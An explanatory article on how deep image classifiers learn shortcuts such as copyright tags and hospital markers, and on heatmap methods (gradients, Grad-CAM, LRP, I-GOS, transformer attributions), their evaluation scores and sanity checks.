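# Explaining and debugging deep image classifiers: heatmaps, structural explanations and counterfactual images

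## What an image classifier can get wrong and what an explanation can show

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as horse, car and aeroplane, or pneumonia and no pneumonia. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. Engineers supply labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the labels, so nobody writes the classification rule by hand. The resulting rule can be accurate and still rely on the wrong part of the picture, such as a marker that hospital staff place beside the patient during an X-ray. Research on explaining classifiers tries to establish what a given network relies on, and debugging uses those findings to repair the network.

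### From pixels to probabilities

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. In a convolutional network, the most common design for images, the first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter produces a map of how strongly some simple pattern, say an edge or a patch of one colour, occurs at each place. Later layers combine these maps, so that units deeper in the network respond to textures and to parts of objects. Near the end the network has reduced the picture to a list of feature values $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

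$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj} h_j + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The probability $p_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$.

Training lowers the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training images, where $y$ is the correct class of each image. Using any feature that correlates with the label can lower this average, so training strengthens the classifier's reliance on that feature, regardless of what the feature represents. A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. It is also called a *spurious correlation* or a *Clever Hans feature*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the last name to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see a face.

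When a shortcut and a valid feature both predict the label, networks tend to rely on the simpler one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call this simplicity bias and count it among the main causes of such faults. The loss may be part of the reason, because its derivative with respect to the correct class's score is $p_y - 1$, which is close to zero for any image that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty. Once the network can classify most of the horse pictures this way from a simple mark in the corner, those pictures contribute almost nothing to further training, and the network may never learn to use the shape of a horse.

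### A copyright tag and a hospital

For years researchers measured progress on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 Flickr photographs with twenty classes of object. About a fifth of its horse photographs carry a copyright tag near the bottom edge. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants of the PASCAL VOC competition noticed the tags for many years.

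In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used these pictures to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. The two scored almost equally on horses, with an average precision of 81.60 for the deep network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector model. Average precision measures, out of 100, how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others. Heatmaps, which colour each region of a picture by its importance to a prediction, highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network but the tag for the Fisher vector model. When the team removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow,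 the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

Deep networks can learn shortcuts too, as this one did. The team had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels at the border, which adds bands of plain blue to most aeroplane pictures. The network had learned to use these bands as evidence for "aeroplane", and a different style of padding changed its output strongly.

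In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a deep network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia receives a higher output than a random one without, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

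Much of the higher figure came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the pooled test set, most pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without therefore paired a Mount Sinai patient with an NIH patient. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, scores 0.861. That rule cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and when tested on each hospital separately, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

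Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either institution. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but other parts of the image also helped identify the hospital. When the team divided NIH X-rays into a grid of 49 cells, on average about 36 of the cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The cells belong to a late layer of the network and draw on a wide area of the image, so this count probably overstates how many separate places identify the hospital. Even so, covering the tokens would most likely not have removed the shortcut.

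A network can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network did so. The strongest evidence that it did comes from training sets that the team built to differ only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals, because Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays and the confidence intervals of its two scores overlap. The rise alone suggests that the network was recognising the hospital, since the X-rays were no easier to diagnose.

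### Accuracy by group

An ordinary test score can fail to reveal such a fault. Suppose we have 500 photographs of horses and 500 of cars, with a tag on 490 of the horse photographs and 10 of the car photographs, and a classifier that uses only the tag. A *group* is the set of images that share both a class and the presence or absence of the shortcut, here the tag.

| Group | Images | Classified correctly |
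|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 490 | 100% |
| Horse without tag | 10 | 0% |
| Car without tag | 490 | 100% |
| Car with tag | 10 | 0% |

Overall accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. *Average group accuracy*, the unweighted mean of the groups' accuracies, is 50%, the same as random guessing. *Worst group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 0%.

Developers choose between versions of a network by testing them on a validation set, which they normally split off at random from the same collection. A set of 200 would hold about 98, 2, 98 and 2 images of the four groups, and the tag classifier would again score 98%. Developers would therefore choose it over a classifier that recognised horses by their shape and was right 95% of the time in every group. Measuring accuracy by group is of limited help, because in the groups with two images it can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

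Delzer and Bender tested this design on a real network. Their 1,000 images showed a small red square on a grey background. The brightness of the square determined the class, and the brightness of the background was the shortcut. The groups had the proportions shown in the table. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on 800 of the images and kept 200 for validation. On the validation set it scored 97.5%, but its average group accuracy was 49.7% and its worst group accuracy was 0%. On a new test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group. It classified every training image correctly because it had memorised the eight images in each of the small groups.

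Networks rely on shortcuts to different degrees. In the same proportions, but with blond hair as the class and the person's gender as the shortcut, the network still had an average group accuracy of 72.7% and a worst group accuracy of 38.2% on test images. Delzer and Bender attribute the difference to gender being more complicated to recognize from a face than a bright background is to detect.

Measuring group accuracy requires someone to have already thought of the shortcut and labelled the images for it. Nobody had done this for copyright tags. Explanations are useful mainly when nobody yet knows which shortcut to look for.

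### Where, in what combination, and what would have to change

A *heatmap*, or *saliency map*, weights every pixel or region of an image by its importance to one prediction. An *attribution method* is the procedure that computes these weights. A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is, and this was enough to draw attention to the corner of the horse photographs.

A heatmap doesn't show how the regions it highlights work together. If it highlights a horse's head, its legs and a tag, the classifier may need all of them or only the tag. A *structural explanation* states how several regions or concepts combine to produce a prediction. A *concept* is a property, such as "striped" or "beak", that a direction or unit inside the network represents. One form of structural explanation lists small sets of image patches, where each set is enough on its own to keep the classifier's confidence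 high. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), an Oregon State University team's review of its own work, reports that for a significant number of images a network can reach a confident prediction in several ways. Recognising a hospital from many parts of an X-ray seems to be an example, and a single heatmap conveys these alternatives poorly.

A *counterfactual image* is an image changed slightly and realistically so that the classifier puts it in another class. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiles on portraits where a bold watermark usually went with a smile. For one unsmiling face, the counterfactual image had a smiling mouth. For another, the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became bolder, which showed that the classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut. The change has to be realistic because a faint, noise-like *adversarial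 perturbation* can also flip a prediction, but it doesn't show a person which concepts the classifier uses.

All of these can describe a single image, but a single image may mislead. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that one test picture can be enough to expose reliance on the copyright tag. That picture must contain the tag, however, and four in five horse photographs do not. Someone who inspects five at random has about a one in three chance of seeing no tag. A *global* explanation describes the whole model's behaviour over many images, for instance by sorting thousands of heatmaps into clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding by clustering, after missing it when they went through heatmaps by hand. But the Oregon State team, which began with global explanations, concluded that it could not build credible ones without reliable explanations of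 single images.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the classifier uses, and *plausible* if it makes sense to a person. If a classifier relies on the tag, a heatmap centred on the horse would be plausible but unfaithful, while a faithful one would look like a malfunction. Choosing the attribution method with the most sensible pictures may therefore mean choosing the one that hides shortcuts. Trust isn't a good guide to an explanation's quality either. In many of the Oregon State team's user studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network without improving their predictions of its output, and sometimes their predictions got worse.

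### Removing part of an image

Many ways of making or testing an explanation depend on taking something out of the picture and measuring the change in confidence. A network has no input that means "nothing here", however, since every pixel must have some value. The usual solution is a *baseline image* $b$, a black, blurred or otherwise uninformative image that stands in for the removed parts. With a mask $m$ that is 1 where the original $x$ stays and 0 where it goes, the edited image is

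$$x' = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The drop in confidence from $x$ to $x'$ then serves as the importance of the removed part.

Any filling used to cover part of an image adds content of its own. On an ordinary chest X-ray, black means air, so a black patch over a lung adds a feature as well as removing one. Zech and colleagues found that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours, so the same patch there would resemble dense tissue. For the network with the aeroplane shortcut, a plain blue filling could count as evidence of an aeroplane.

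The edited picture may also be unlike anything in the training data, since few photographs contain a black rectangle with sharp edges. Training on ordinary photographs did little to determine the network's output on such a picture, so its confidence can fall because evidence was removed, because the rectangle is unfamiliar, or both. Blurring avoids the sharp edges but leaves colours and rough outlines, so it removes only some of the evidence. A sensible precaution is to repeat the measurement with several baseline images and compare the results with those from an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture.

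### Four tasks of debugging

Debugging starts with a suspicion, which may come from a heatmap that highlights an unexpected region, a counterfactual image that alters a watermark, or a drop in accuracy at another hospital.

The next step is to confirm the fault by changing the suspected feature and as little else as possible. A good example is cutting the tag from a horse photo and pasting it onto a car photo. If the classifier relies on the tag, the first edit should lower its score for "horse" and the second should raise it, and a clumsy edit is unlikely to produce both results. When the feature is spread over the whole image, as with the hospitals, it can't be cut out, so the experiment has to be done on the training data instead.

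Developers can then correct the classifier by changing the data, the training objective or the network's internal features. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier to be insensitive to whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back.

The last step is to check the correction on images that show the shortcut without the class, or the class without the shortcut. The pneumonia researchers tested their classifier on X-rays from other hospitals, where it did better than one with standard training. Such images are often scarce. With only two validation images in each small group, Delzer and Bender could not reliably choose between corrected versions of a network. The check should also include new explanations, because a network that can no longer use one shortcut may depend on another.

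## How to make a heatmap

Some attribution methods compute a heatmap from derivatives of the classifier's output, some divide the output among the units of each layer, and others cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Most of the basic methods were built for convolutional networks before 2021, and many methods now used for newer networks adapt them. Below, $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's output for class $c$ on image $x$, either the score $z_c$ or the confidence $p_c$.

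### Gradients

The simplest method computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Close to a given image, a smooth function is almost linear:

$$f_c(x+\delta) \approx f_c(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, and an *input gradient* heatmap shows their absolute values. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel, which makes the heatmap sharper. Gradients of deep networks tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

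The approximation holds only for tiny changes, and covering a copyright tag is a large one. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) point out in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* that in a highly nonlinear network, the effect of tiny changes may be a poor guide to the effect of changes big enough to alter the prediction.

A gradient heatmap can miss an important feature when the output is saturated. Suppose the output equals a feature's strength $t$ up to $t = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. In an image with $t = 2$, the derivative is zero, so the heatmap gives the feature no weight, even though removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. The softmax function causes the same problem. The derivative of the class probability $p_c$ with respect to the class score $z_c$ is $\partial p_c / \partial z_c = p_c(1-p_c)$, which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 0.001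 at 0.999. Differentiating the score $z_c$ instead of the probability avoids the softmax problem, but units inside the network can also saturate.

*Integrated gradients* repairs the fault by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $b$ to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with $t = 0$ in the baseline, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a weight of 1, which is the full difference in output. The weights of all pixels always add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(b)$. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the derivative at about 20 points along the line.

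The factor $x_i - b_i$ makes the heatmap depend heavily on the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets zero weight regardless of its effect on the classifier, so a heatmap with a black baseline never highlights the black parts of an X-ray. When Qi and colleagues used a grey baseline, they found many false positives among nearly black and nearly white pixels.

### Feature maps and relevance

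Grad-CAM computes gradients only as far back as a late layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each with $Z$ positions. It weights each map by its average derivative, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

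Enlarging $L$ to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap. In many convolutional networks, each feature value $h_k$ is the mean of one map, and the score is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant $b_c$. The derivative of the score is then $w_{ck}/Z$ at every position, and before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the cells of $L$ add up to the score minus $b_c$. The heatmap is coarse because $L$ has only 14 by 14 cells for VGG19, an older convolutional network, and 7 by 7 for ResNet-50, where each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

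*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) produced the heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share among the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. In the simplest rule, a unit's share is proportional to its contribution. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and passes $a_j w_{ji}$ to unit $i$, then

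$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{a_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'i}}\,R_i.$$

If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive relevance 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the pixel weights add up to the output. This property is called conservation. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiLRP* that it distinguishes LRP from methods that only rank pixels. But every type of layer needs a rule that preserves the total, and new network designs keep introducing new types.

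### Covering parts of the image

Other methods need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work when its internals are inaccessible. *Occlusion* slides a grey patch across the image and records the drop in confidence at each place. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$ and computes

$$\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x\odot m_n)\,m_n.$$

A pixel's weight is roughly the average confidence over the images in which it stayed visible. LIME divides the image into *superpixels*, small areas of similar colour. It hides random subsets of them and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible. It uses the linear model's coefficients as the superpixels' weights.

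*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's confidence when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of region $i$ is the confidence that it adds, averaged over all orders in which the $n$ regions could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

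If either of two regions is enough for a confidence of 0.9, the first to appear adds 0.9 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.45 over the two orders. If the classifier needs both regions and has zero confidence with only one, the second to appear adds 0.9, and each again gets 0.45. The two heatmaps are identical even though the classifier works differently in the two cases. An exact calculation for 49 regions would require testing about 560 trillion subsets, so programs such as SHAP approximate the values.

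### Deletion and insertion scores

A common way to compare heatmaps from different methods is to remove or restore pixels in order of their weights and measure the classifier's confidence. For the *deletion score*, a program replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the baseline image, a few at a time, until nothing of the original is left. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction removed, and a lower score is better. For the *insertion score*, the program starts from the baseline image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

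Take an image of four patches. The confidence is 0.9 at the start, and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the patches disappear. Each removal covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the deletion score is

$$0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\tfrac{0.5+0.2}{2}+\tfrac{0.2+0.1}{2}+\tfrac{0.1+0}{2}\right) = 0.3125,$$

or about 0.31. A worse heatmap might rank the decisive patch last and give confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, for a score of 0.69. If restoring the patches in the first order gives 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.60.

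Conventions differ between papers. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages the confidences measured after each removal and leaves out the starting value, which would give 0.20 in the first example. With thousands of pixels, the two formulas give nearly the same result. More confusingly, the pixel deletion test in *DAVE* (2026) removes the *least* important pixels first, so a good heatmap keeps the confidence high.

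### Searching for the best mask

The deletion score also suggests a way to make a heatmap, which is to search for a small region whose removal lowers the output as much as possible. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed this in 2017. Write $\Phi(x,m) = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot b$ for the edited image, where each value of the mask can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The objective is

$$\min_m\ f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big) + \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m).$$

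The first term is the output after removal. On its own, it would favour removing the entire image, so the second term grows with the amount removed. The third term, *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth, connected regions. The heatmap is $1-m$, which is brightest where the mask removes the most.

Gradient descent starts with the full image and repeatedly adjusts the mask in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. It can get stuck in a *local optimum*, a mask that no small adjustment improves even though a very different mask would be better. In two examples from Qi and colleagues, the search settled on a person in a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and on the grass in a photograph of an impala.

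Their own method, I-GOS, exploits the fact that one very low value of the first term is known in advance. At $m = 0$ only the baseline image remains, and its output for the class should be close to the minimum. I-GOS therefore replaces the gradient of the first term with an average of gradients along the line from the current mask to $m = 0$:

$$\nabla^{\mathrm{IG}} f_c(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial f_c\big(\Phi(x,\tfrac{s}{S}m)\big)}{\partial m},$$

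usually with $S = 20$. This average tends to point more directly at the baseline and past the local optima on the way. I-GOS then adds the ordinary gradients of the two penalties, which keep the mask from removing everything. To choose the step size, it tries a large step and shrinks it until the objective falls by enough.

No one has proved that this procedure converges. If the output were a quadratic function of the mask with its minimum at the baseline, the average would be the ordinary gradient multiplied by $(S+1)/2S$, and I-GOS would move in the same direction as ordinary gradient descent. Any advantage must come from the more complicated shape of real networks, so it has to be shown by experiment. Qi and colleagues ran both methods with the same penalties at three settings, and I-GOS reached a lower objective each time (for example, 0.61 instead of 0.68), which is direct evidence that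 it finds better optima.

They also scored the heatmaps on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For VGG19 at the full resolution of 224 by 224, I-GOS had a lower deletion score than the older mask method (0.034 versus 0.048) and a higher insertion score (0.52 versus 0.42). Plain integrated gradients had an insertion score of only 0.26. On ResNet-50, I-GOS took about 6 seconds per image, compared with 17 for the older method.

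A mask can also lower the output by acting as an adversarial perturbation. On a picture of a daddy longlegs, a mask may only need to break each thin leg at one point. It would get a good deletion score, but a poor insertion score, because the few removed pixels are not enough on their own for the network to recognise the animal. I-GOS guards against such masks by using a blurred baseline image, which adds no sharp edges, and by adding different random noise to the image at every point on the line to the baseline. The smoothness penalty also helps.

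Qi and colleagues measured what the smoothness penalty and the noise contribute by leaving each of them out. Without the smoothness penalty, the deletion score on VGG19 at full resolution improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion score fell from 0.52 to 0.37. The adversarial masks would therefore look better if only deletion were measured. Without the noise, the insertion score fell to 0.42. At 28 by 28, the noise made almost no difference, because a coarse mask cannot cut thin lines.

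Even with these guards, I-GOS tended to break important features without covering all of them. The same group's next method, iGOS++, therefore adds the goal of insertion to the objective:

$$\min_m\ f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big) - f_c\big(\Phi(x,1-m)\big) + g(m).$$

The image $\Phi(x,1-m)$ shows only what the mask $m$ removes, so the highlighted region must now be enough for a high output as well as necessary for it. The penalties $g(m)$ include a new smoothness term,

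$$\mathrm{BTV}(m) = \sum_u e^{-\nabla x(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta,$$

where $u$ runs over the pixels and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are settings. The exponential is close to 1 where neighbouring pixels have similar colours and close to 0 at a sharp edge. The mask can thus change at the outline of an object at little cost, but pays a high price for changing in the middle of a uniform part.

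According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% at a resolution of 7 by 7, and from 59% to 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. We should expect some gain, because iGOS++ optimizes almost the same quantity that the score measures. The larger gain at fine resolutions is more informative, because adversarial masks had been the main obstacle there.

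Qi and colleagues observed that mask optimization methods such as I-GOS usually work poorly when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. This limits their use for debugging, because developers often want to explain wrong predictions.

### Heatmaps for vision transformers

Many recent classifiers are *vision transformers*. A typical one cuts the picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, instead of sliding filters over it, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called *attention* updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. The original design adds a class token, from which the last layer computes the scores.

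The attention weights look like a ready-made heatmap. *Attention rollout* multiplies them across layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

where $A_\ell$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$ and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the part of each token that skips the attention step. No class appears in the formula, so the heatmap for "horse" is the same as the one for "car". *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of ImageNet pictures one by one, once from the least important and once from the most important. The difference between the two areas, which should be large, was 0.27 for attention rollout and 0.34 for LRP. The paper's own method reached 0.38.

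Researchers have adapted most of the older approaches. LeGrad, from 2025, uses gradients with respect to the attention weights. AttnLRP supplies LRP rules for the operations inside a transformer. TIS removes subsets of tokens. Because a transformer can process any number of tokens, TIS doesn't need a baseline image to replace the missing patches. For each image, MDA searches for the order of patches that gives the best deletion and insertion scores. Schinagl and colleagues' method, AHA, trains a second network to produce heatmaps with good scores in a single pass, and can refine each heatmap with a few gradient steps.

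Schinagl and colleagues compared all these methods except AttnLRP on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of the original design. They averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred baseline images.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
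| LeGrad | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
| MDA | 0.16 | 0.61 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| AHA | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM comes last, yet *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a default for most vision transformers because it needs little compute and is generally reliable. The paper tests 13 methods on eight networks and bases its recommendation mainly on the *pointing game*, which counts how often the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on ViT-B/16, where a random pixel would score about 0.61. But a heatmap that correctly highlights a shortcut outside the object fails the pointing game. The deletion and insertion scores are more relevant for debugging. Based on those scores, TIS is preferable when a second per image is acceptable,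 and LeGrad is preferable for large collections. AHA is attractive for a classifier that developers will inspect often, but they must train a new explainer for each new classifier. AHA's scores also overstate its quality somewhat, since it trains on approximations of them.

A method that works well on one network design may fail on another. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the average rank correlation between the methods' pointing scores on different networks was only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking everywhere. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, Grad-CAM scored 0.55, lower than choosing a random pixel would. *HiLRP* attributes the low score to the lack of a final feature map, but the benchmark team found a 7 by 7 map. They also found that its activations were much flatter than those in a comparable network, which seems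 the better explanation.

AttnLRP has no rules for several newer designs, such as those that merge patches from layer to layer. When Nishankar and colleagues applied it to five of these designs, the total relevance fell to zero or grew several times over. The heatmaps still tended to highlight the object, so looking at them would not have revealed the problem. The group's own method reduces these designs to four types of operation and gives each a rule that keeps the total relevance constant. So far, the evidence for this method comes from its developers.

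### Choosing a method, a baseline image and a resolution

The choice of method sometimes depends on running time. In the same benchmark, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM took under 30 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients about half a second, LIME 1.5 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds. Fast methods suit a first pass over thousands of images, and RISE or LIME suits a classifier that returns only its outputs. Mask optimization takes several seconds per image, which is justified when the suspected feature is small and the prediction is confident.

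A blurred baseline avoids artificial edges, but the blur must be strong. Qi and colleagues, part of the Oregon State team, found that the blur in earlier work sometimes left enough of the object for the network to recognise it, so they used a stronger one. The team checks that the network's confidence on the blurred image is close to zero. Blurring leaves features that are already smooth almost unchanged, so a black or grey baseline would be better for the plain blue bands beside the aeroplanes. With integrated gradients, the baseline should also differ in colour from whatever feature the developer suspects.

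Coarse heatmaps are easier to read and less prone to adversarial masks, but fine ones can show thin or tiny features. Insertion scores tend to be higher at coarse resolutions, because each step restores a larger piece of the picture with its surroundings. For I-GOS on ResNet-50, the score was 0.66 at 7 by 7 and 0.58 at 224 by 224. The lower score doesn't mean that the finer heatmaps were worse, and methods can be compared fairly only at the same resolution.

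### A printed character on chest X-rays

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a case where a heatmap's resolution mattered. The Oregon State team applied iGOS++ to a convolutional network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. For some patients, the iGOS++ heatmap highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image, which had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap highlighted only the general chest area.

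The team then blurred the chest but kept the character sharp, and the network still classified the image as COVID-19. A blurred chest retains some information, such as its overall brightness, so the test is most convincing if the same image without the character gets a low confidence. The team recommends this check for any blurred baseline. Classifiers also generalized significantly better after the team removed the characters from the data, which is further evidence that the network had relied on them.

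## How to test a heatmap, and what it cannot show

The finding about the printed character on the chest X-rays became solid only after the Oregon State team edited the images. Few heatmaps are checked that carefully, so it helps to know in advance whether an attribution method responds to the classifier at all. Deletion and insertion scores answer this only partly, because they depend on the network's output for damaged images unlike those in its training data. The first test below takes the least computation, since it needs no training.

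### Randomizing the network

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when that knowledge is gone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of each earlier layer in turn, until the whole network was random. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. Their measures included the rank correlation between the two heatmaps' pixel values and the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which estimates how alike two pictures look.

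Randomizing the layers of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, changed the gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps but not those from *guided backpropagation*, even when the entire network was random. Guided backpropagation computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at every unit during the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. The integrated gradients heatmaps changed only partly. In the heatmap for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were random, although the signs of the heatmap's weights no longer matched the original. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by $x_i - b_i$, which carries features of the photograph into the heatmap.

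A slower version of the test retrains the network on shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels for more than 95% of the training images, but it can only guess on new ones. In such a network, guided backpropagation still gave positive weight to most of a handwritten digit.

Heatmaps of this kind resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single convolutional filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. Within a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. Even a random filter therefore produces a heatmap that shows the outlines of objects.

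In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of pictures can decide the result. A random network reacts to the handwritten digit in an MNIST picture because the picture contains nothing else, and a trained network uses the same digit to classify the picture. The two heatmaps could therefore look alike even if the attribution method were perfect. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have one object near the centre.

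They therefore average the effect of training over all the tasks $t$ from which a picture $x$ could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big],$$

where $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. In one of their tasks, half of the digits had lost their bottom half, and the network had to detect which. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave this network a clearly different heatmap from the random one. Reviews such as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeat the 2018 finding that guided backpropagation is independent of the network's parameters, and these digits contradict it. But the revised test is easy to pass, since a difference on one task is enough. Yona and Greenfeld concede that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

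Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the score. For each pair of matching patches in heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term for the average weights by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would do very well. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain their good scores.

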